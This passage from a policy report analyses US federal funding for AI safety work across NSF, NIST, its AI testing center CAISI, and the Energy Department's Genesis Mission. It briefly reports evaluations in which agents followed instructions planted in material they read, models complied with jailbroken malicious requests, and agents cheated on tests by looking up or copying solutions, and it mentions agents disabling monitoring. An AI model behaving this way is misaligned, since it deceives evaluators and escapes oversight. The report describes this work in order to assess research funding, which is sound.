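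| Safety in control systems | Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | Broad |
| AI security agenda | National Academy of Sciences | $250,000 | Broad |
| Testing tools for language models | Lehigh | $300,000 | Broad |
| Evaluation of language models | Part of a multi-university project | $300,000 | Broad |

The awards total about $4.2 million, of which $0.6 million is core, $2.3 million adjacent and $1.35 million broad. Most last several years, so researchers receive much less than that in any one year.

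Even these totals depend on which NSF figures one uses. NSF expects to pay Tulane $597,729 but had obligated only $418,410 when a copy of its records appeared online. Another NSF listing shows $367,129 for the Cornell award, probably because it leaves out future installments.

In 2024, NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, more than all nine grants combined. A few awards this large can add more to the total than dozens of individual grants, which is another reason to be careful with a sample.

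### Computing time instead of cash

NSF also supports researchers through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which it started as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on government supercomputers, or for cloud credits and other help that companies donate. The lab receives no money, so it still needs a grant to pay its staff.

The pilot's original purpose was close to AI safety. Drexel Magazine's *Matthew Stamm and Edward Kim* lists five goals for the first projects, including testing AI systems, making them more interpretable and less vulnerable to attack, and advancing models that align with human values. Drexel had two researchers in the first cohort, which the government announced in May 2024. One of the university's projects, which is adjacent to AI safety research, uses learning methods modeled on the brain to make language models more transparent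 and easier to oversee.

Computing access is hard to value in dollars. At a commercial price of $2 an hour, 20,000 hours on a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models, would be worth $40,000. The government's cost might be higher or lower, and a company that donates idle machines may give up almost nothing. Because no grant is awarded, the time may not appear in the award database. An estimate of federal alignment funding should therefore list it separately.

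Interpretability researchers may need this help more than most researchers, since running the largest open-weight models requires many expensive processors. The Northeastern facility can save them that expense.

In August 2026 NSF announced another $100 million for regional computing hubs, which it will set up with states, universities, companies and philanthropies. The hubs' stated purpose is to help scientists use AI in their own fields, so an interpretability team would have to compete for computing time with chemists and climate researchers.

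## Budget and staff cuts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology

Unlike NSF, NIST does most of its research itself. In FY2025, its program for AI, quantum science and biotechnology spent about 55% of its money on staff pay and benefits and 8% on grants, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Its ability to contribute to alignment research therefore depends mostly on how many scientists it employs and what it asks them to measure. The president has twice proposed deep cuts to the agency. Congress rejected most of the first proposal, but NIST still lost more than 700 people.

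### What a measurement agency does for AI

NIST develops measurement methods, helps industry write voluntary standards, and supplies materials that other laboratories use to check their own measurements. For example, it sells peanut butter whose fat content it has measured very precisely. If a food company tests the peanut butter and gets a different result, it knows something is wrong with its equipment.

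NIST mostly supplies test data, evaluations and guidelines for AI. Its data was used to build MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits that many students have used to train their first neural network. NIST has also tested face recognition software for more than 20 years by running many companies' algorithms on the same images, which it keeps private so that nobody can train on them. In 2019 it reported that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. NIST is not a regulator and could not make the companies fix this, but their customers could use the results to compare products.

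Alignment research could benefit from the same kind of shared measurement. If one company reports that its model lied in 1% of tests and another reports 3%, the first model may be more honest, or its tests may have given it fewer reasons to lie. Nobody can tell which without running the same test on both models, preferably a test that neither company wrote.

NIST could also provide an AI equivalent of its reference peanut butter: models with a known flaw that researchers could use to check their detectors. Its evaluators did something similar in TrojAI, scoring detectors on models with planted Trojans. Doing the same with models that had learned to deceive would be core alignment research.

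A standards agency can do only a limited amount at this stage because researchers don't yet agree on how to measure honesty in a model. An early standard could do harm, because companies would train their models to pass the test, and a model might pass by learning to recognize the test.

### What the president proposed and what Congress enacted

The president requested $831.9 million for NIST in FY2026, $325 million (28%) less than its FY2025 budget. NIST's laboratory programs would have lost $150 million, and the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers, would have lost its entire $175 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a larger decrease, about $628 million, because it compares the request with FY2024. That year's budget, unlike FY2025's, included $303 million in earmarks, which are sums Congress sets aside for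 outside projects it names, such as a new university building.

Congress instead gave NIST $1.85 billion, an apparent 60% increase over FY2025, but more than a third of the money, $663 million, was for earmarks. These pay for almost none of NIST's own work, and the agency's budget assigns them only four staff positions. *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (AIP's FYI, 2026) leaves earmarks out of most of its charts.

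Excluding earmarks, NIST's budget rose by about 2%, but the laboratory programs lost $13 million, or 1.5%. Kevin Stine, director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, called these "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen (CyberScoop, *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities*, 2026).

The table breaks down the budget in millions of dollars. The figures come from the *NIST Budget Update* presentations that NIST budget and policy officials Gates and Szakal gave in March and June 2026.

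| | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 request | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Buildings and repairs | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

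The FY2027 request is thus somewhat higher than the $800 million in ASME's comparison.

NIST's laboratories are at greater risk of cuts in FY2027 than they were in FY2026. The House offered NSF far more than the president requested, but its bill would give NIST's laboratories slightly less than he requested and 14% less than their FY2026 level. The House total for NIST is still much higher than the president's because it keeps the Manufacturing Extension Partnership and adds earmarks. Those earmarks would cost more than twice as much as reversing the cut to the laboratories.

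The Senate's plans for the laboratories are less clear. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of its bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for the laboratories. That total is slightly below the comparable FY2026 figure of $1.18 billion if it excludes earmarks, but the laboratories could face a large cut if it includes them. A small decrease seems more likely, because Stand Up for Science Foundation found that the Senate kept most civilian research accounts close to their FY2026 levels.

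### How NIST lost more than 700 people

Zhang (2026) reports in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* that NIST's workforce shrank by 17% in 2025. More than 700 people left. Only about a tenth of the departures were dismissals, although those got the most attention.

On March 3, 2025, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 NIST employees who were still in their probationary period, which usually lasts a year. Forty-two of them worked on the semiconductor programs created by the CHIPS and Science Act, according to Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025). Axios (2025) reported that none of the 73 were technical staff. A court later ruled that the government's mass firings of probationary employees were illegal, but it did not order agencies to rehire everyone.

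About 80 people left NIST through the deferred resignation program. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Agency Workforce Changes*, employees who agreed to resign or retire by September 30, 2025, could stop working and keep their pay until then. The program accounted for 63% of departures at NASA but only about 11% at NIST, although the personnel data may have missed some late participants. The same data show no completed layoffs at NIST.

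Roughly 550 people, more than three-quarters of the total, must have left in other ways. Zhang does not break this number down for NIST, but most probably retired, took other jobs or reached the end of temporary appointments. Some might have stayed without the threat of layoffs, which Axios had reported the agency was bracing for even before the March dismissals.

The hiring freeze that began in January 2025 made these losses last. NIST would normally have replaced many of the people who left, but new hires in 2025 came to no more than 2% of the workforce at any of the science agencies Zhang examined. A freeze also shrinks an agency haphazardly, because the agency loses whoever decides to leave, and these may be the people with the best offers elsewhere.

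As a result, NIST lost a large number of staff even though Congress rejected the proposed budget cut. The president's FY2026 request would have reduced the staff of NIST's main research account from the equivalent of 2,650 full-time workers to 2,007. The actual number in FY2025 was 2,218, about two-thirds of the way to that target. This figure understates the loss, because someone who left in March still counts as almost half a full-time worker for that fiscal year.

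Congress put some limits on staff cuts in the FY2026 law, which requires agencies to give 45 days' notice of layoffs, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. This requirement does not keep employees from retiring or let agencies replace those who do.

### What the departures meant for AI work

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of the agency's AI research along with its work on cybersecurity and statistics, lost about 89 people in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff. It had 289 left at the start of 2026. These figures are the best available evidence of NIST's loss of AI staff, because there appears to be no public count of the AI specialists who left.

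Stine told a federal advisory board on information security that the shortage had forced his laboratory to focus on fewer priorities, CyberScoop reported. He said it would "adequately resource" emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. That would shift the shortage to other work, such as checking the encryption products that federal agencies buy. The 30 most recent checks had taken an average of 348 days. NIST had cut its backlog from nearly two years to about six months since 2020, but the manager of that program said it would be much further along if it had kept its staff.

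The cuts may also affect AI research, because it relies on the same computer security experts. A good test of whether an AI agent can break into a computer requires someone who knows how break-ins happen. Cybersecurity Dive reported retirements from NIST's computer security division, whose staff were already overworked. The division also manages the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of software flaws.

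### The $55 million for AI research

In the statement accompanying the FY2026 bill, Congress protected NIST's AI budget separately, telling the agency to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, including "up to $10,000,000" to expand this work through CAISI, the AI testing center. NIST therefore could not meet the minimum through the center alone, or cut AI spending below $55 million to offset cuts elsewhere in its laboratories. Congress did not specify which AI questions NIST should study.

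NIST set its AI budget at $56 million, about 7% of what its laboratory programs received. The center's base budget was $11 million of this, leaving about $45 million for other AI work.

| NIST's AI budget | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $51.0 million | $56.0 million | $73.0 million |
| Obligations | $38.2 million | $70.0 million (planned) | $73.0 million (planned) |
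| Positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Full-time equivalent staff | 67 | 82 (planned) | 111 (planned) |

NIST obligated only 75% of its AI funding in FY2025, compared with 97% of its quantum funding and 98% of its biotechnology funding, so the problem seems specific to AI. Vacancies probably do not explain the difference, because all three programs had about 83% as many full-time workers as positions. A more likely cause is that NIST delayed contracts and grants while the administration decided what it wanted from the AI center. NIST did not give a reason in its budget submission.

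The agency kept the unspent money and planned to obligate it in FY2026, so that year's planned obligations exceed the appropriation by $14 million. Adding the FY2025 appropriation to the FY2026 obligations counts most of that $14 million twice.

The use of the $45 million outside the center is harder to determine because NIST does not divide it by subject. The agency says its AI work is meant to make measurement of "performance, reliability, and security" consistent through guidelines, benchmarks and standards. Its recent publications give a better idea. In March 2025 it revised its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems, which gives researchers and companies a common vocabulary for describing those attacks. It also offers Dioptra, free software that measures how much an attack damages a model's performance. Both are broad research because they concern attacks on AI systems.

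The president's FY2027 budget request would increase NIST's AI budget while cutting its quantum program by 32% and its biotechnology program by 35%. All $16 million of the AI increase beyond inflation would go to the testing center, and NIST's other AI work would stay at about $46 million. The request would also bar NIST from paying to publish research unless a law requires it or a federal agency approves in advance. NIST can post its own reports online, so this would probably affect journal articles more than guidelines.

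### The manufacturing and infrastructure centers

NIST's largest new AI projects outside the testing center focus on using AI in industry. On December 22, 2025, it announced two centers, one for manufacturing productivity and the other for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, will operate both and calls each an "AI Economic Security Center" (MITRE, 2025). CyberScoop reported that together they will cost $20 million. NIST announced them a month before the FY2026 bill became law, so it may be paying for them partly with money from earlier years.

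The manufacturing center is supposed to help American companies make valuable products more efficiently. The infrastructure center will study how companies that provide water, electricity and internet service can keep running when attackers use AI against them. According to NIST, both centers will develop AI agents and encourage companies to adopt them. NIST (2026) announced in August that it is also using them for two of its projects under the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for AI in science.

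NIST also set aside up to $70 million over five years for a third, larger project, an institute on AI in manufacturing, according to Manufacturing Dive's coverage of the MITRE centers. NIST expected to name the winner of the competition within months, but Gates and Szakal still listed the institute as unannounced in June 2026. The Manufacturing USA program, which has a separate budget, funds the institute.

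These projects could in principle include alignment research. If the infrastructure center tested an agent that controls the pumps at a water plant, checking whether a hacker can fool the agent with false sensor readings would be broad research, while checking whether the agent ignores its operators' limits when it detects no monitoring would be core research. The announced goals fit the hacker test much better. Most of the manufacturing work falls outside all three classes because it aims to make factories more productive.

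No NIST project outside the testing center appears to be aimed at misalignment itself. Some of the $45 million probably supports adjacent work, such as better methods for evaluating language models, but we can't reliably estimate how much. Even a small share would matter because the field has so little funding. At 5%, NIST would be spending about $2.3 million a year on adjacent research, as much as the four adjacent NSF grants found by web search will provide over their full terms.

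## The federal AI testing center and its budget

NIST's testing center is better equipped than the rest of the agency to study misalignment. In the summer of 2026, its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits the center with some of the best technical staff in Washington. But the center's budget is about $11 million, or 0.6% of what Congress gave NIST for FY2026. It lost two directors in 2026, and in June White House officials told it to stop publishing its evaluations.

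### The center's money since 2024

Congress first funded the center in March 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, by setting aside up to $10 million of NIST's FY2024 budget. For FY2025, Congress passed a full-year extension that kept funding for most agencies at about the same level and set no new sum for the institute. For FY2026, it again set aside up to $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ.

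The words "up to" make the $10 million a ceiling, so NIST could have spent less. Many accounts leave those words out. For example, in an April letter to House appropriators, ARI (2026) and 25 other organizations described the money as "allocated" to the center. The signers, who included the alignment research group FAR.AI, asked for more money for NIST's AI work, including interpretability, but named no figure.

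| Fiscal year | Decision or proposal | Amount for the center |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Instruction from Congress | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | Full-year extension | No separate sum |
| 2026 | Instruction from Congress | Up to $10 million |
| 2026 | NIST's budget | $11.0 million |
| 2027 | President's request | $27 million or $28.0 million |
| 2027 | Full-year appropriation | None as of December 8, 2026 |

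NIST does not explain why it lists $11 million for the center when Congress named $10 million. Congress told the agency to spend at least $55 million on AI, and NIST budgeted $56 million, so the extra million probably went to the center. Inflation is a less likely explanation, because NIST added only $947,000 for inflation to its whole AI budget before calculating the FY2027 increase, and the center's proportional share would be less than $200,000. The $11 million may still be within Congress's $10 million limit, because the limit applied to expanding NIST's AI work through the center, and NIST could count some of the center's existing work separately.

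For FY2027, NIST's budget submission adds $16 million to the center's $11 million, for a total of $27 million. In June, Gates and Szakal put the total at $28.0 million. The difference matches the inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work, so they seem to have assigned the whole adjustment to the center.

Transformer reports that the center also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their technology. Together with its appropriation, that would give the center about $15 million in 2026. But NIST's accounts show a $4.3 million transfer for "IT modernization" in FY2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, and no such transfer in FY2026. If that transfer was part of the loan, the center got some of the money earlier than Transformer's figure implies.

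The center (CAISI) receives $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work, or about a fifth, though people sometimes credit it with the whole amount. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) lists CAISI's $10 million correctly, but then counts the center twice by saying that the remaining $45 million includes the work of "the AI Safety Institute", which is the same organization.

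All of these are budget figures. NIST reports obligations only for its AI program as a whole, so there is no public record of how much the center has committed.

### The request to more than double the budget

The administration wants the center to grow while most of NIST shrinks. It requested an increase of $16 million beyond inflation. Of that, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign AI systems to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models. NIST says this work would promote AI that "protects free speech and American values", so it could include testing models for political bias.

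NIST's list of the 34 positions it would fill includes five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, four research engineers and two "senior cyber offense specialists". Neither alignment nor interpretability appears in any job title, although a research scientist could work on either. The highest salary is about $169,000. A leading AI company may pay several times that for the same skills, so the center would have to recruit people who have reasons other than pay to work there.

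The agency also set a target for the center. With the new money, it would publish eight reports on frontier models in FY2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from FY2029 instead of five. This target gives the center a reason to run many quick tests, because a study of whether a model conceals its goals could take a year and would still count as one report.

Congress has not decided on the request. Neither Gates and Szakal's table of the House bill nor the Senate committee's summary of its bill gives a separate figure for the center. Under the House bill, NIST could expand the center only by cutting its other laboratory work roughly as much as the president proposed. Until Congress passes a full-year bill, the center has to operate at about its FY2026 rate.

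### Staff and leadership

There appears to be no official count of the center's staff, but NIST's budget allows a rough estimate. In FY2026, the NIST program that includes AI planned to spend about $238,000 in pay and benefits per full-time worker. At that rate, $11 million would pay for about 46 people if the center bought nothing else, or about 25 if it spent 55% of its money on staff, as the whole program did in FY2025. The loan could pay for more staff, and people borrowed from other agencies might not appear in these figures. Based on these estimates, the 34 proposed hires could double the size of the center.

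The center has also lost staff, including its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who left in February 2025, before the first renaming. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, mentions other departures but doesn't give a number.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, became the center's director. In 2022 he had helped develop a method for finding what a language model internally represents as true, even when its answers are false. A government would need similar methods to detect deception in a model.

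Burns lasted four days. According to Transformer, the White House intervened to remove him, partly because of its hostility toward Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the administration had responded by declaring it a supply chain risk, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. There is no public evidence that his alignment research was the reason. But many of the people best qualified to lead this work have been employed at Anthropic or a competitor, and a political test of this kind would exclude some of them.

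Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had a more conventional background in government. He had led the Department of Energy's Office of Science and later worked at MITRE. He resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the center's acting head, and Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The center still had no permanent director on November 8, according to ABC News. Raman can keep it running, but he also leads NIST, which has about 2,500 people and faces deep proposed cuts. A permanent director would have more time to recruit researchers and argue for a long-term project on misalignment.

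### What the center studies

The center mostly tests AI models. In May 2026 it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported, but it had published only a handful. One probable reason is that companies let the center test their models voluntarily, sometimes before release, and would share less if they expected the center to publish every result.

The center also expanded its testing in May through new agreements with companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the center had kept evaluating models after its 2025 renaming, despite expectations that it would turn from safety to speeding up AI. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer says the department gave no explanation.

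The main public work since June 2025 shows what the center has emphasized:

| Date | Work | Main subject | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek models | Foreign models, security and censorship | Broad |
| Late 2025 | Examples of AI agents cheating on tests | Accuracy of evaluations | Adjacent |
| January 2026 | Request for comment on AI agents | Security | Broad |
| January 2026 | Draft practices for benchmark tests | Measurement | Broad |
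| February 2026 | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Security, identity and interoperability | Broad |
| May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Foreign models | Broad |
| By August 2026 | Evaluation of GLM-5.2 and preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 | Foreign models, including their cyber abilities | Broad |

The first DeepSeek evaluation is typical. The center gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those built on the American models. When the center used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results are useful to a company choosing a model, but they concern attackers and dishonest users and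 provide little evidence about what a model does when everyone using it is honest.

The center's mission includes biological risk, but its published work barely covers it. In late 2024, when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published evaluations of Anthropic and OpenAI models that included biology. Since the 2025 renaming, the center seems to have published no comparable report on an American model, and it uses American models mainly to compare with Chinese ones. It probably still tests for biological risks privately, since NIST lists them among the reasons it needs more money.

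The center's closest published work to misalignment is on AI agents that cheat on tests. Its researchers found that some agents that were supposed to break into a practice computer looked up the solution online instead. Others that were supposed to fix a bug in a program copied the fix from a later version. In both cases, the agents passed the test without doing what the testers intended.

The center was mainly concerned that cheating makes test scores misleading, so this is adjacent research. A core project might use the same examples to study why some models cheat more than others, whether they hide it, and whether they also cheat outside tests. The center has the staff and model access for such a project.

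The request for comment dealt mostly with attackers, but the center also asked about misaligned agents, which cause security problems on their own by exploiting a flaw in their instructions or pursuing the wrong objectives. Staff can raise the subject this way under a security mission. But asking the public about a problem costs much less than researching it, and the center has published no major study of deceptive models.

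The unpublished evaluations may include such work. Researchers outside the government have no way to know, and they can't use the results.

### Whether it makes grants

The center does not appear to make research grants. It has no public grant competition, and the FY2027 request would not create a sizable one. Of the $16 million increase, NIST planned to spend about $5.1 million on pay and benefits, $3.0 million on research contracts and $0.8 million on grants. The rest would mostly go to computing equipment, communications and other services.

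Even if all $0.8 million in grants went to alignment researchers at universities, the total would be little more than one typical NSF award. Professors who want money to study misalignment therefore have to look elsewhere. The center can still influence outside research in other ways, such as by advising DARPA and NSF on AI Forge or by publishing a test that other researchers use.

### Why the reports stopped

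On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on security and innovation in advanced AI. It directed the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share those assessments with AI developers and researchers.

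A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, they included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Their concerns included Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. The center was supposed to continue testing models privately and working with other agencies.

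There is a reasonable argument for keeping some results secret. A report that one model is much better than the rest at breaking into hospital networks would help hospitals prepare, but criminals could also use it to choose a model. The argument is weaker for misalignment research, because publishing a better way to catch a model that cheats would be of little use to hackers and would let other researchers improve the method. The center could also publish its methods while withholding dangerous details, as it presumably did with its earlier evaluations.

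The halt may have had exceptions. By late August, the Wilson Center's audit had counted published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If these came out after June 9, officials were letting the testing center publish on Chinese models while holding back its work on American ones.

Within weeks, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that public evaluations help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He also supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with the center. Budd raised the halt in June, although ABC News dates questions from Congress about it to August.

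The administration has been no more open about what replaced the reports. The executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. Officials finalized the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that they had not released it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a later attempt by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project to get the documents. The group sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government, but Cairncross's office then declined to produce key ones.

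Because the center has a role in the framework, this secrecy also covers some of its current work. The public can't tell whether the government now tests new models for deception or only for dangerous abilities. As of November 8, ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing its research, and the administration had announced no date for resuming publication.

### Reporting to the White House

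The center is still part of the Commerce Department, but the White House has taken a growing role in running it. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The story summarizes reporting by The Information, which did not name the three officials. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as a reason for the move and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

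In ABC News' slightly different account, two former government officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both stories rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer ABC News' specific questions. An informal arrangement leaves no public rule about who can change the center's findings or stop a report.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the AI industry. If the center found that a popular American chatbot often lied about whether it had finished its work, the administration might prefer not to publicize the finding, because it wants other countries to buy American AI. This conflict of interest predates the new arrangement. NIST had justified the center's larger budget partly as a way to increase "global adoption of American AI", and the Commerce Department exists to promote American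 business. But the White House has more power over the center than other parts of the Commerce Department do, and more interest in the political effect of its reports.

Supporters reply that the center would have more prominence this way, and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence. The center seems to have tested at least one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models shortly before the administration put export controls on them, but Transformer found that the center's work had little influence on the decision. Technical experts who report directly to Kratsios might have more influence. For alignment research, this could mean that someone involved in such decisions can explain why a model that passed its safety tests might still be unsafe.

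The case for more money is harder to assess. The president asked Congress to more than double the center's budget, but agencies start preparing budget requests many months in advance, so this one was probably well under way before Lutnick's invitation. Congress would also have to provide the money, and some lawmakers may be less willing to fund a center that no longer shows them its results.

The evidence favors the critics on publication. Cairncross helped order the halt, and the center's senior officials would now report to him and one other person. No one has publicly shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing a change while the reports stay secret.

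### The bill to put the center into law

The executive branch created the center. As FedScoop notes, Congress has never formally authorized it, so a commerce secretary could close it or give it a new mission without asking Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act to change that, and the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously a week later, on June 25, 2026.

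The bill would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, restoring the abbreviation CAISI. It authorizes $20 million a year from FY2027 through FY2032, for a total of $120 million. The annual amount is about twice the center's FY2026 budget but less than the president requested for FY2027. Congress can appropriate more than it has authorized, but opponents of a larger budget could cite the authorized amount.

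Obernolte himself called the amount insufficient. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he proposed raising it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much the center would need. Transformer also gives a procedural reason, a House rule that stopped the committee from authorizing more than $20 million. He withdrew another amendment that would have removed the limit on how many specially recruited technical experts the center could hire. That limit might matter as much as the money, since normal federal hiring is slow and the center competes with AI companies for the same people.

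PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act* lists the center's proposed duties, including voluntary, confidential evaluations of frontier models, voluntary standards for security and robustness, and benchmarks of what models can do. The center would also look for vulnerabilities, such as ways to steal a model or extract private data from it, and coordinate with defense and intelligence agencies. These duties are mostly broad research. They could include alignment research, since measuring the risks of AI could include measuring deception, but they do not require it.

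A law would make the center harder to close and might help it recruit people who worry about losing their jobs after the next election. It would not necessarily lead the center to resume publishing. The bill would protect information that companies share with the center from public disclosure and from use by regulators. Companies would then probably share more, but the center might be able to publish less of what it learned.

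The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more authority. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Departments of Energy, War or State. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience handling nuclear secrets. Moving there could help the center run large experiments on models' internals, though it would probably not make the center more open.

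Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million for the center and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The center would license and oversee independent organizations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire one of these organizations but could ignore its recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats oppose that provision as written, and according to Transformer, the bill has almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

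The narrower bill is more likely to pass, but little time remains. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee's June vote as the bill's latest action. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, Obernolte will have to reintroduce it.

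## The Department of Energy laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy's laboratories have much of what the AI testing center lacks, including supercomputers, staff with security clearances and long experience with systems that nobody can fully test. AI Forge excludes the laboratories, so their scientists depend mostly on the department's own budget to study AI. Since November 2025, the department has built its AI work around the Genesis Mission, which pays researchers to use AI in science. A small part of that money goes to checking whether the AI is dependable, but no award appears to be aimed mainly at misalignment.

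### Why the laboratories matter

The laboratories own some of the world's fastest supercomputers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) also shows several new ones that the department is adding with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle. A laboratory scientist can run an open-weight model on one of these machines and record all of its internal computations, but has to compete for time with researchers simulating fusion reactors and exploding stars.

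Security clearances matter because a weapons designer at Los Alamos would know whether a chatbot's answer about warhead design is nonsense or dangerously accurate. A company's staff may not know, because they generally can't see classified weapons information.

The laboratories have also spent decades certifying things they can't test directly. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in a test in 1992, yet every year the directors of Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia must assess whether the country's weapons still work. One method compares margins with uncertainties. Suppose a component must deliver at least 50 units of energy, and simulations and laboratory experiments suggest that it delivers 80, give or take 15. The margin is 30 and the uncertainty is 15, a ratio of 2. If the ratio fell below 1, the component might fail.

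Alignment researchers also need evidence about situations they can't safely create, such as an AI agent with a real chance to disable its own monitoring. They could borrow the weapons laboratories' practice of stating how much can go wrong before a system fails. That margin would be much harder to estimate for AI, because alignment researchers have nothing comparable to the equations of physics that weapons scientists can use.

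### The order and the platform

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The energy secretary runs the mission within the department, and Kratsios coordinates the other agencies. The mission's central project, the American Science and Security Platform, is supposed to connect supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. A chemist might use the platform to have an AI agent propose a catalyst, simulate it, and instruct a robot to make it.

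The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and the department eventually announced 26. The order also gave him 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. It provided no money and made the work "subject to available appropriations".

Trump's order has detailed instructions on security, such as vetting users and protecting data, but does not mention interpretability, assurance or uncertainty. The word "alignment" appears once, referring to the match between the scientific challenges and the administration's priorities. In 2024, under Biden, the department proposed a similar program with safe and trustworthy AI models as one of its four main parts, but Congress never passed the bill to authorize it.

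Department of Energy slides list teams named "Safety and Security" and "Model Evaluation" within the Transformational AI Models Consortium, the group of laboratories that develops the platform's models. Another team works on "AI Self Improvement", which raises the same concern about drift as AI Forge's challenge on continual learning. If the safety team studied whether self-improvement changes a model's goals, that would be core research. But the slides give only the teams' names, and "Safety and Security" could just as easily mean protection against hackers.

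### From the first awards to October 2026

The department has announced money for Genesis in several overlapping stages, so adding up the announcements would count some of it twice.

| Date | Announcement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Awards for the science cloud, AI models, robotics and data | Over $320 million |
| March 2026 | Open call for research projects | About $294 million expected |
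| July 2026 | 278 projects chosen from the call | No total given |
| July 2026 | Contributions from companies and other partners | Over $800 million |
| July 2026 | Commitments by more than 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion |
| October 2026 | 12 large projects and six small ones | $159 million for the large ones |

The December awards funded foundational work. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) lists the models consortium, 14 projects on robotics and automated laboratories, and 37 projects that prepare data and develop models. Some of the money came from the July 2025 tax and spending law, which set aside $150 million for AI models at the department.

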